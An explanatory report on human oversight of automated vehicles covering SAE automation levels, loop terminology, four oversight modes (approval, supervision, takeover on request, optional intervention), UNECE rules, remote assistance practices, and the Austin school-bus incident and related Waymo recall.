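# Human oversight of automated vehicles: approval, supervision, takeover and optional intervention

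## Levels of driving automation and what "the loop" means

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system performs some or all of the driving. The term covers both a family car that keeps its lane and distance on a motorway while the driver watches and a taxi with nobody in the front seats. In most automated vehicles, a person still has some role. Depending on the design, that person may have to approve a manoeuvre, watch the road continuously or take the wheel when an alert sounds, or may be free to intervene only if they choose. "Human oversight" is the collective name for these arrangements.

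Whether oversight makes a vehicle safer depends on what the person has to do and whether people can do it. Car engineers describe the person's role using numbered levels of automation, which specify who does which part of the driving. Psychologists, military writers and people who work on AI policy speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The loop terms are more confusing because driving researchers and policy writers mean different things by them.

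### What driving consists of

*The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) divides driving into three nested tasks by timescale. The operational task is steering, braking and accelerating, which happen over milliseconds to seconds. The tactical task is changing lanes or getting through a junction, which takes seconds to minutes. The strategic task is choosing a destination and a route, which happens at intervals of minutes to hours.

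Automation engineers are concerned with what they call the "dynamic driving task". ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, reports that this covers all the "real-time operational and tactical functions" needed to drive in traffic. It excludes strategic decisions, such as choosing a destination, so a passenger who types an address into a driverless taxi is not performing the task.

For oversight, the most important division within the dynamic driving task is between moving the car, which means steering and setting its speed, and noticing and responding to things such as a cyclist, brake lights or a fallen branch. Engineers call the second part object and event detection and response. A system can be very good at the first part while a human remains wholly responsible for the second, and most automated cars on sale work this way.

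### The six levels

SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, first issued its classification in January 2014 as J3016. The table uses the level names from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | When the system fails or reaches its limits | Where it works |
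|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, after an alert or an evident malfunction | Set conditions |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
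| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The "set conditions" in the last column are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the makers designed the system. A domain might be dry motorways with a central barrier, or a few districts of a single city. The makers don't claim that the system can drive competently outside its domain, so the edge of the domain is one of the places where a human may suddenly be needed.

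The other event is a system failure. Engineers call the response to either event the fallback. SAE International (2016) defined it as either continuing to drive or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a vehicle whose trip cannot or should not continue. SAE also warned that being able to drive and being able to perform the fallback are separate abilities. A Level 3 system can drive but may not be able to perform the fallback, so it needs a person to hand over to.

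The captions in the joint international version of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), show how Levels 3 and 4 differ after a failure. At Level 3, the person in the vehicle is expected to take over. If they don't respond, the remaining option is a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane. On a live motorway, that is better than driving on blind, but still undesirable. The Level 4 example involves a more severe failure, a complete loss of power, yet the system still reaches a minimal risk condition without help.

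Everyday examples make the middle of the table easier to hold on to, and SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the public, supplies one for each level:

- **Level 2:** lane centring and adaptive cruise control running at the same time. The car stays in its lane and keeps its gap to the car in front. The driver watches throughout and corrects it, and counts as driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel.
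- **Level 3:** a "traffic jam chauffeur". In a slow motorway queue the car does all the driving and the person may look away. When the queue clears, the car reaches the end of its operational design domain and the person has to drive again.
- **Level 4:** a local driverless taxi, possibly without pedals or a steering wheel. If something breaks, the taxi has to bring itself to a stop, because it may have nobody aboard who could do it.

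No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Level 2 systems, by contrast, are common. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* cites a Chinese ministry figure from July 2026 that puts their "penetration rate" in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent.

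### Which edition applies

The April 2021 edition was current for five years. A standards catalogue now lists a successor, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, which has 52 pages, up from 41. Research published before that date uses the 2021 edition or an older one.

The new edition keeps six levels but replaces their short descriptions with ones that state the human's role. The description of Level 2 now includes "continual driver supervision necessary". Level 3 is automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". At Level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". These descriptions reflect the familiar division of labour, but SAE International cautions that the actual definitions are elsewhere in the document.

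A person at Level 3 has no duty to watch the road but must react to an evident malfunction, even if no alert sounds. A malfunction that would be evident to anyone driving, such as a burst tyre, may be much less evident to someone absorbed in a film.

Both editions of J3016 are voluntary, and SAE International describes the document as a set of definitions, not a safety standard. Regulators still use its levels. Global Times reports that a mandatory Chinese standard, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, explicitly applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

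### What a level does not tell you

A level of driving automation applies to the feature in use, so the common term "a Level 2 car" is strictly inaccurate. The same car can run at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later, and the driver's duties change with the level.

A level also describes the role that designers expect the human to play, whatever the human actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and neglects to watch the road, and says this driver "still has the role of driver". This rule is sensible, because otherwise drivers could give up the role just by not paying attention. But it means that a level number doesn't show whether people do what the designers expect, and a Level 2 system is still Level 2 even if all its drivers watch their phones.

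The numbering is also misleading because SAE International intends the levels to be "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements and do not rank them by automation or safety. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, their review of the criticisms, that hardly anyone treats the levels this way. They cite a survey in which 92 percent of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, at a time when no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. They also expect the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 to become harder for drivers to notice, because newer Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel and may change lanes on their own initiative. The two levels can feel nearly identical, even though drivers must watch the road at Level 2 and do not have to while a Level 3 system is driving.

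Specialists also make mistakes with the levels. Kim and colleagues place lane keeping assistance at Level 1, whereas SAE International excludes it from the classification because it only intervenes momentarily. The system Kim and colleagues describe keeps the car centred, so it is closer to lane centring, which SAE does classify. Their evidence on what a better scheme would need is thin, since it comes from a three-hour workshop with seven experts, and they concede that nobody has yet proposed a clearly better one.

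### Where the loop comes from

The term "the loop" comes from control theory. In a closed loop, a controller senses the state of something, acts on it, senses the result and acts again. *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a driver braking for a stop sign. The sign grows in the driver's field of view, and the rate at which it grows guides the driver's braking. Braking then changes how fast the sign grows, and the cycle repeats until the car stops. If a computer takes over the braking, there is still a closed loop, but the driver is no longer part of it.

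Merat and colleagues trace the phrase "out of the loop" to a patent on automated aircraft control that Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace filed in 1972. Meilander mentioned situations in which "the controller could be left out of the loop" while the computer directs the planes, but did not define the phrase further. It took on a negative meaning through experiments later in the 1970s and in the 1980s, in which pilots left out of the loop were slower to notice that an aircraft's handling had changed and recovered less well.

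In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a ten-step scale describing who makes decisions. It runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and decides whether to tell the human. At the early steps, the computer offers options or recommends one. At the fifth, it chooses an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At the sixth, it tells the human its choice in time for the human to stop it, and otherwise goes ahead. Later versions of the scale describe this as a limited time to veto.

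These neighbouring steps differ in what happens when the human does nothing. At the fifth step the machine waits for approval, so an inattentive operator holds it up, whereas at the sixth it acts unless the operator objects, so an inattentive operator lets everything through. J3016 does not make this distinction. A car that waits for the driver's consent before each lane change and one that changes lanes unasked can both be Level 2, provided that the driver supervises. Partly for such reasons, some researchers have tried to adapt Sheridan's ten steps to driving, although Kim and colleagues report that this scale has confused its users too.

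Writers on autonomous weapons later applied the loop terms to a single decision, the use of force. The 2012 Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* distinguishes three categories. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a human watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. The terms have much the same meaning in AI governance. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it, and "human on the loop" that a person supervises a system that acts without waiting for approval.

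### The driver's loop

Driving researchers went another way. When Merat and colleagues set out to define "out of the loop", they were sixteen specialists from universities, research institutes, carmakers and the US road safety regulator, and they discovered that they did not agree among themselves on what the loop was. Some of the literature called drivers out of the loop as soon as they let go of the wheel. Other authors reserved the phrase for drivers who had stopped paying attention. The group's solution was to use both criteria, physical control and monitoring:

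- A driver is **in the loop** when physically controlling the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation.
- A driver is **on the loop** when monitoring the situation without physically controlling the vehicle.
- A driver is **out of the loop** when doing neither. The same goes for a driver who is in physical control but is not monitoring.

That last clause covers a driver who steers by hand while reading a text message, even with no automation involved. Monitoring requires the driver to understand the situation, including what the automated system is doing, and how it is likely to develop, as well as watch the road. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as parts of a continuum. A driver who rests their hands on the wheel while the system steers, and feels the forces on it, is still partly in the steering loop.

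The two usages of "the loop" classify some drivers differently. A driver who watches the road while the car steers, and who presses a button to permit an overtaking manoeuvre, is in the loop in the AI governance sense because the manoeuvre requires the driver's consent. For Merat and colleagues, the same driver is on the loop because the car is steering. Both usages place an attentive Level 2 driver on the loop if the car needs no permission for its manoeuvres. They differ again at Level 3. Someone answering email in a traffic jam is out of the loop in the driving sense, yet may have to drive within seconds. In the weapons sense, "out of the loop" suggests that no human has any part to play.

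Merat and colleagues also had concerns about Level 3. In principle, its designers deliberately take the driver out of the loop, and driver monitoring only has to confirm that the person is awake and able to notice an alert. In practice, they suggest, the driver may need to stay on the loop to be fit to take over. They thought further experiments were needed to test whether people can go straight from out of the loop to in it, without a period of watching in between.

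The rest of this report uses the terms approval, supervision, takeover on request and optional intervention for the forms of oversight. Approval corresponds to "human in the loop" in AI governance, and supervision to "human on the loop". When this report describes a driver as in, on or out of the loop, it follows Merat and colleagues in referring to what the driver is doing at the time, whatever the level of the system.

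## Four oversight modes and how to tell them apart

Because writers use the loop terms in different ways, it helps to sort oversight by what the vehicle does if the human does not answer, steer or brake, which is easier to observe. Vehicles respond to this inaction in four different ways, and each corresponds to a mode of oversight.

Under approval, the vehicle does not carry out a given manoeuvre until a human says yes. For example, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), UNECE's rules for Level 2 systems, prohibits a car from beginning a manoeuvre it has proposed unless the driver confirms it.

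Under supervision, the vehicle acts by itself, while a human must watch it constantly and correct it without being prompted. If the human does nothing, the vehicle carries on, even if it is making a mistake.

Under takeover on request, the human may stop watching but must resume driving when the vehicle issues a request. The request starts a time budget, which ends when the system can no longer handle the situation. If the human has not responded by then, the vehicle should stop on its own, although a Level 3 system may be able to do no more than stop in a live traffic lane.

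Under optional intervention, a human may stop, advise or redirect the vehicle, but its designers do not rely on this for safety. If the human does nothing, the vehicle is just as safe, although it may wait behind a parked van for longer than a human driver would.

An engineer can run this test on a closed track with somebody sitting idle in the driver's seat. The test can't show whether people will manage what a mode requires of them. For that, it also helps to ask who must notice the problem, how long the human has to respond, and whether the human is required to pay attention.

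| Mode | If the human does nothing | Who must notice the problem | How long the human has | Is attention a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The vehicle waits | The system must see a reason for the manoeuvre; the human must see whether it is safe | As long as the vehicle can safely keep waiting | Yes, when a request comes |
| Supervision | The vehicle carries on, right or wrong | The human, unprompted | Whatever the traffic leaves, often seconds | Yes, continuously |
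| Takeover on request | The vehicle should stop itself when the time budget runs out | The system, except for evident malfunctions | The time budget | No, but the person must stay fit to respond |
| Optional intervention | Nothing changes | The system | No limit on which safety depends | No |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, treats catching a system's errors as more demanding than taking over when it fails or reaches its limits. By that ranking, the difference shown in the column on noticing makes an SAE Level 2 driver's job harder than a Level 3 driver's, even though the Level 2 system is less capable.

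In all four modes, a person can affect the vehicle during the trip. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and distinguish it from slower work, such as retraining a system after engineers find the same error in many cases.

### A stalled lorry at 110 km/h

An invented scenario shows how much the mode matters. A car is travelling at 110 km/h, about 31 m/s, on a dry motorway when a broken-down lorry comes into view in its lane, 300 metres ahead. The car's system misclassifies the lorry as an overhead sign and plans no braking. UNECE also requires Level 2 cars to have automatic emergency braking, but suppose that this fails for the same reason.

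If somebody brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car needs 31² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 69 metres, to stop. It covers the other 231 metres in 7.5 seconds, so somebody has to start braking within that time, unless the car can swerve.

Under supervision, a driver who is watching sees the lorry straight away but can't see that the car isn't going to brake for it. A working system might brake gently, at 3 m/s², starting about 160 metres from the lorry. Until then, a car that is going to stop behaves the same as one that isn't. A driver who waits to see whether the system will brake therefore has about three seconds, from 160 metres down to 69, to realise that it has missed the lorry and get a foot on the brake. Braking at the first doubt leaves more time, but a driver who always does this loses much of the system's convenience.

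Suppose the driver looks down just as the lorry comes into view. UNECE lets five seconds pass before the car has to warn a driver whose eyes are off the road. By then 145 metres remain, and the driver has about two and a half seconds to look up, understand and brake. A more insistent warning can come as late as three seconds after the first, when the lorry is 52 metres away and the car can no longer stop in time. Both warnings prompt the driver to look at the road without identifying the lorry.

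Approval does not help here, because a system that plans no manoeuvre has nothing for the driver to approve. The car would stay in its lane at 31 m/s, and a driver who relied on being asked would get no warning before hitting the lorry. If the lorry were instead in the next lane and the car proposed moving into that lane, approval would help, since the car would stay clear if the driver refused or failed to answer. A Level 2 car that asks before changing lanes therefore still needs supervision between requests, because approval can block a wrong manoeuvre but cannot start one the system has failed to propose.

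Under takeover on request, the driver is allowed to read email until the system alerts them to take over. The system issues that alert only if it detects that it has reached a limit. If it misidentifies a lorry with high confidence, it issues no alert, and the driver learns of the problem too late to act.

The outlook is better if the system corrects its reading at 300 metres and immediately issues a request. It can then give the driver about 4.5 seconds before it has to start a gentle stop by itself, or 7.5 seconds if it brakes hard. Even 7.5 seconds may be too short for a swerve. *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (Maggi, 2022) describes simulator experiments in which drivers could cope with a lane change only about 10 seconds after a handover began, and those handovers were not emergencies. At this speed the car travels 310 metres in 10 seconds, so it should be able to brake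 by itself.

With optional intervention, the car might be a driverless taxi. A passenger might look up and press a stop button, or a remote employee might be watching the right camera feed, but neither has a duty to watch or intervene, and the misreading doesn't trigger a call for help. The vehicle therefore depends on its other sensors and software to detect the lorry. If they also fail to detect it, the designers were wrong to claim that the vehicle could do without a human.

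### Cases that look like another mode

Some cars could announce a manoeuvre and carry it out unless the driver objects within a few seconds. Under the do-nothing test this is supervision, however long the driver has to object, because the car acts if the driver does nothing. It matches the sixth step of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The on-screen message and cancel button make it look like approval.

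Definitions that use terms like "in the loop" and "on the loop" can miss the difference between a veto and approval. *Human - Artificial Intelligence Teaming for Automotive Applications* (Spyrou, Kappatos and Anagnostopoulou, 2024) describes a human on the loop both as someone who can override the system's action and as someone who gives permission before it. If an inattentive driver doesn't respond, the system acts under the first arrangement but not under the second.

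The original text of UNECE's Regulation 171 clearly distinguished driver-confirmed manoeuvres, which the driver has to approve, from system-initiated ones, for which the car only had to give notice. Where possible, the notice had to come at least three seconds ahead, in which time a car at 31 m/s travels 93 metres. That wording is not a safe guide to the current rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the countries present later voted 41 to 0 to remove the references to system-initiated manoeuvres, because readers might have thought that the regulation already permitted them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a newer set of amendments that does address these manoeuvres, including on roads other than motorways, and its *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the responsible committee adopted the set in June 2026.

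Hands-free driving can be just as misleading. Under the original regulation, a car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds hands-free, or after ten at most if the driver is visibly watching the road. The June 2026 amendments provide for periods without these prompts. A separate April 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow such periods on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

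A driver with folded arms is still supervising, though they may feel like a passenger. If they watch a lorry approach and do nothing, the car carries on towards it, just as it would if their hands were on the wheel. With folded arms, they take slightly longer to start steering after noticing the lorry, and the car travels about 15 metres in each extra half second.

Driver monitoring complicates the test a little. If the driver's eyes stay off the road, UNECE requires the car to escalate its warnings and then begin stopping, at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away. This resembles takeover on request, in which the system alerts the driver because it has reached one of its own limits. But the driver's gaze triggers these warnings, so a driver who stares at the lorry without acting doesn't get them.

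GlobalAutoRegs reports that when the amendments came up in January 2026, Norway's delegate still feared that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems "too close to ADS" (the automated driving systems of Level 3 and above). The two kinds of system remain distinct by definition because the driver has the same duty to watch as before, but Norway's concern about how drivers will behave is reasonable. UNECE warns that the better a system is, the less drivers are likely to supervise it, and that they may even confuse it with full automation.

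A single trip can also involve several modes. When a car switches from Level 3 in a traffic jam to Level 2 afterwards, the driver's role changes from takeover on request to supervision, but the driver may still expect an alert before anything goes wrong. UNECE tries to prevent this by requiring a Level 2 status display that drivers cannot mistake for that of an automated driving system in the same car. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, similarly asks regulators to make the roles of driver and "fallback user" clear and consistent.

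Maggi found that drivers were more engaged with the steering after handovers they initiated than after handovers the system initiated. After system-initiated handovers, their gaze also tended to wander.

Driverless vehicles can change oversight mode too. A British proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, concerns automated vehicles that receive instructions from road safety agents, such as to pull over or avoid a road. Some vehicles could hand control to a person on board, while others could use remote intervention. Suppose a driverless taxi stops at a cordon and waits for a remote employee to confirm a way past. The taxi is under approval for that manoeuvre, even if the rest of its trip involves only optional intervention.

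### Four conditions for a human to make a difference

The case for human oversight usually rests on a simple expectation: when the automation gets something wrong, the person will put it right. In any given emergency, this requires four conditions to hold at once:

- The person has the information that something is wrong.
- The person is attending.
- The person has enough time to act.
- The person has the power to change the outcome.

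A driver who first looks up 40 metres from the lorry has the information, is paying attention and has a working brake pedal, but still hits the lorry. Hard braking would reduce the impact speed to about 20 m/s (72 km/h). That may save a life, so the driver's power to change the outcome is a matter of degree.

All four conditions are necessary, so small weaknesses compound. If each condition held in nine out of ten emergencies, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about two thirds of them (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice the conditions are not independent, since a person who is short of time also takes in less information.

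The modes meet these conditions in different ways. In approval, the vehicle provides some of the information with its request and delays the manoeuvre to give the person time. Takeover on request relies on an alert to restore the person's attention and on a time budget long enough for them to respond. Under supervision, drivers must gather the information and stay attentive themselves, and the traffic determines how much time they have. With optional intervention, the designers commit to making the vehicle safe even when none of the conditions is met.

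Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) arrived at a similar list for AI systems in general in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues later proposed five preconditions, three for monitoring a system and two for intervening.

| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
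|---|---|---|
| Information | Epistemic access: enough knowledge of the situation and of what would reduce the risk | Information availability; information interpretation |
| Attention | Part of self-control | Information detection |
| Time | Not a separate condition; time pressure weakens epistemic access and causal power | Part of information availability and of intervention feasibility |
| Power | Causal power | Oversight capability; intervention feasibility |
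| No counterpart | Fitting intentions | Willingness, as part of oversight capability |

The largest difference concerns time. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that hinder oversight, alongside exhaustion and conflicting roles. That makes sense for a framework that also covers university admissions, where an overseer can put a file aside until tomorrow. For a driver, though, a few seconds may be the only difference between a near miss and a crash, so time should be a separate condition in driving. Article 14(4) of the European Union's AI Act, in the version that Sterz and colleagues quote, has a similar gap. It lists what an overseer must be able to do, including understanding, overriding and stopping the system, but does not specify how much time the overseer should have.

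Without enough time, the driver has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a means of control that only seems to make a difference. One of their examples is a stop button that doesn't work. A working brake pedal is hardly more useful when the vehicle is five metres from a stationary lorry.

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to include the ability to keep one's attention on the task, so lacking it need not be the person's fault. They imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. However conscientious that person is, they lack self-control in this sense, and the oversight is ineffective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same definition.

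A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and will make the effort. A driver may lack them despite having an obvious reason to avoid hitting a lorry, for example because they also want to finish a text message. Drivers who can't stay attentive and drivers who don't try both fail the attention condition, but they need different remedies. A penalty might deter a driver from texting but would do little for one whose mind has drifted after two uneventful hours.

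The finer division that Gaube and colleagues make helps clarify the information condition. In the lorry scenario, the information is available through the windscreen, and a watching driver detects it. Interpreting it is difficult, because the driver has to conclude from the absence of braking that the system has failed.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people link information with power. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had a real choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the participants actually knew less.

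Even when all four conditions hold, a vehicle may not be safer with a person overseeing it, because someone who can intervene to prevent a crash can also cause one. A driver who mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard at 110 km/h may be hit from behind. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can introduce errors. They reserve the word "synergy" for a higher standard, in which people correct the system's mistakes and leave its correct behaviour alone, so that the two together do better than either would alone. Showing that human oversight makes a vehicle safer overall therefore requires counting the crashes that people cause by intervening as well as those they prevent.

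## Approval before a manoeuvre

The most familiar example of approval is the lane change. Suppose a Level 2 car is following a lorry at 100 km/h, although its driver has set a cruising speed of 120. The system could overtake but needs the driver's consent, so the lane change takes five steps:

1. The system detects that the lorry is holding the car up and that the next lane looks free.
2. It proposes a lane change on the display, often with a sound.
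3. The driver checks the mirrors and the blind spot and confirms, typically with the indicator stalk.
4. The indicator flashes for a few seconds while the system checks the next lane again.
5. If the lane is still free, the car moves over. Otherwise it stays where it is.

A driver who misses the message at the second step loses a little time behind the lorry, but one who confirms without looking relies entirely on the system's own check.

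The system has to check again because traffic moves while the driver decides. UN Regulation No 79, the older set of rules on steering equipment, includes a formula for this check. It applies to lane changes that the driver commands, but the same reasoning holds for those the driver confirms. The car must not start moving over if a vehicle coming up from behind in the next lane is closer than

$$S = (v_r - v)\,t_B + \frac{(v_r - v)^2}{2a} + v\,t_G$$

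Here $v$ is the speed of the car changing lanes and $v_r$ the speed of the vehicle behind. The formula assumes that the driver behind starts braking after $t_B = 0.4$ seconds, brakes at a moderate $a = 3$ m/s², and ends up $t_G = 1$ second behind the car. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and the other vehicle at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the three terms are 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 metres, so the limit is about 43 metres.

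Suppose the faster vehicle is 100 metres back when the proposal appears. The driver takes five seconds to look and confirm, and the indicator flashes for another three. In those eight seconds, the faster vehicle gains 67 metres, which leaves it 33 metres behind. The car must therefore stay in its lane, even though the driver may have been right to think there was room.

### Who starts the manoeuvre

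The UN rules divide manoeuvres into three kinds, according to who starts them. Regulation 79 labelled them with letters but set detailed requirements only for the first. Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, uses plainer names.

| Kind of manoeuvre | Regulation 79 | What the driver does | If the driver does nothing | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Category C | Orders the lane change | The car stays in its lane | The driver decides; the car only executes |
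| Driver-confirmed | Category D | Answers a proposal from the car | The car stays in its lane | Approval |
| System-initiated | Category E | Watches, and objects if necessary | The car changes lanes | Supervision |

The first two kinds have the same outcome when the driver does nothing, but they differ in how prepared the driver is likely to be. A driver who orders a lane change has already seen a reason for it and has probably looked at the next lane, while one who answers a proposal may have been thinking about something else until the message appeared, and has to assess the traffic from scratch.

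The June 2026 amendments to Regulation 171 cover system-initiated manoeuvres. UN vehicle rules normally take effect after governments have had about six months to object, so these amendments will probably take effect in early 2027. Countries that apply them will then allow cars to make more manoeuvres without first getting the driver's approval.

In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, Tesla made this change years earlier with a software update. In October 2018 it released Navigate on Autopilot, a system that follows a route along motorways. At first the car suggested lane changes and the driver had to confirm each one. In April 2019 Tesla let owners turn off this confirmation. With confirmation off, the car announced each lane change and carried it out unless the driver cancelled it. The system remained at Level 2 and Tesla still told drivers to supervise, but drivers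 who used the new setting now supervised lane changes instead of approving them.

Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried the new setting in May 2019 and complained that the car cut in on other vehicles without leaving enough room. The testers' impressions, from a limited number of drives, don't show how many of those lane changes drivers would have refused if asked. A proper comparison would require confirmation from one group of drivers but not another, and run long enough for the first group to get used to giving it.

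### Putting the question to someone elsewhere

A driverless vehicle has nobody at the wheel to confirm a manoeuvre, so its operator employs remote staff to provide guidance when needed. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries in the United States, compares the job to that of a haulage dispatcher who advises drivers about problems such as an unusual road closure. Aurora's staff cannot steer or brake the lorries. If nobody responds, the lorry is supposed to handle the situation without help, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

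Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, works on a larger scale. It described its process in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. When the driving system meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software assigns the request to a free agent certified for that type of question. The Autopian quotes a Waymo statement that the questions are often multiple choice. The agent looks at the scene, answers, and returns to a common pool to wait for a request from another vehicle, so nobody follows a particular car through its trip.

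Requests to agents range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission. The agent spends most of that time looking and deciding, since the median one-way transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines.

Waymo also says that the vehicle can reject the agent's answer. The driving system controls steering and braking throughout, checks each suggestion against what its sensors detect, and should refuse an unsafe path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle received a suggested route but waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. This is the same kind of second check as in the confirmed lane change. It works well when an answer has gone out of date, because the sensors can detect a cyclist who appears after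 the agent has answered.

Whether this counts as approval depends on what the vehicle does before the answer arrives. According to the letter, the system resolves the "vast majority" of its questions before an agent responds, so the agent's input is optional in those cases. But Waymo (2026) says in a filing to California's public utilities commission about darkened traffic lights that its vehicles "wait until their requests are addressed". If a vehicle waits for an answer before crossing a junction, that crossing requires approval, regardless of what the company calls it.

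May Mobility, a smaller operator, comes closer to the textbook form of approval. It told the same senator that its agents can suggest driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", or approve such choices when the vehicle proposes them. As at Waymo, the onboard system can still reject, adjust or delay what the agent has approved.

### The German technical supervisor

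German law requires remote approval. Sections 1d to 1f of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, permit driverless vehicles in authorised operating areas only if each has a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the driving function and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle must be able to drive without that person monitoring it constantly.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street with a solid centre line, and a driverless shuttle behind it can get past only by crossing the line, which traffic law forbids. Under section 1e, the shuttle must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, such as crossing the line, and sends the data needed to judge it. Under section 1f, the supervisor must assess the proposal and may release the shuttle only if the data are sufficient to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.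 The shuttle must not carry out a manoeuvre specified by the supervisor if it would put people at risk.

The German sequence has two advantages over sending a question. First, the vehicle has already reached a minimal risk condition, so a slow answer causes delay but should not add much danger. Second, the supervisor decides whether to approve a specific manoeuvre, such as crossing the line to pass a van, and so knows what the vehicle will do if they agree. With a question about a fact, the remote worker has to guess how the vehicle will act on the answer.

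### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 showed the drawback of asking about a fact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central barrier, and Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. The weather was clear and the road dry.

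An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car overtook it on the right and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

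Most of the conditions for useful oversight seem to have been met. The agent received a direct prompt, so nobody had to notice the problem unaided. The car was stationary and could have kept waiting. The agent also had enough authority, since a one-word answer set the car moving. Either the information was inadequate or the agent misread it, and the NTSB has not yet explained which. The bus had extended stop arms, but the preliminary account does not describe the images that the agent received.

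The agent mistakenly replaced the vehicle's correct decision with an illegal one. If the agent had never replied, the car would presumably have stayed where it was for longer, as the law required. The form of the question also made a mistake easier, because answering "No" released the car, and people usually think of "no" as the cautious reply. If the prompt had been "May I pass this bus?", answering "No" would have kept the car in place.

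Waymo's safeguard, the vehicle's right to reject an answer, did not prevent the pass. Such failures can be expected when a vehicle asks about a fact it is uncertain of, because it has little basis for recognising a wrong answer. A vehicle can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist independently of the agent, but this one asked about the bus because it was uncertain whether the signals were active. A collision check may also classify passing a stopped bus as safe if no child is in the road at that moment. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice.

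### Other school bus incidents and the recall

The mistake in Michigan does not explain Waymo's other school bus incidents. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an inquiry after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's opening document, the car passed close to children getting off and then continued past the stop arm on the other side.

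In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a series of these incidents to its software. Waymo had programmed its vehicles not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the road. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

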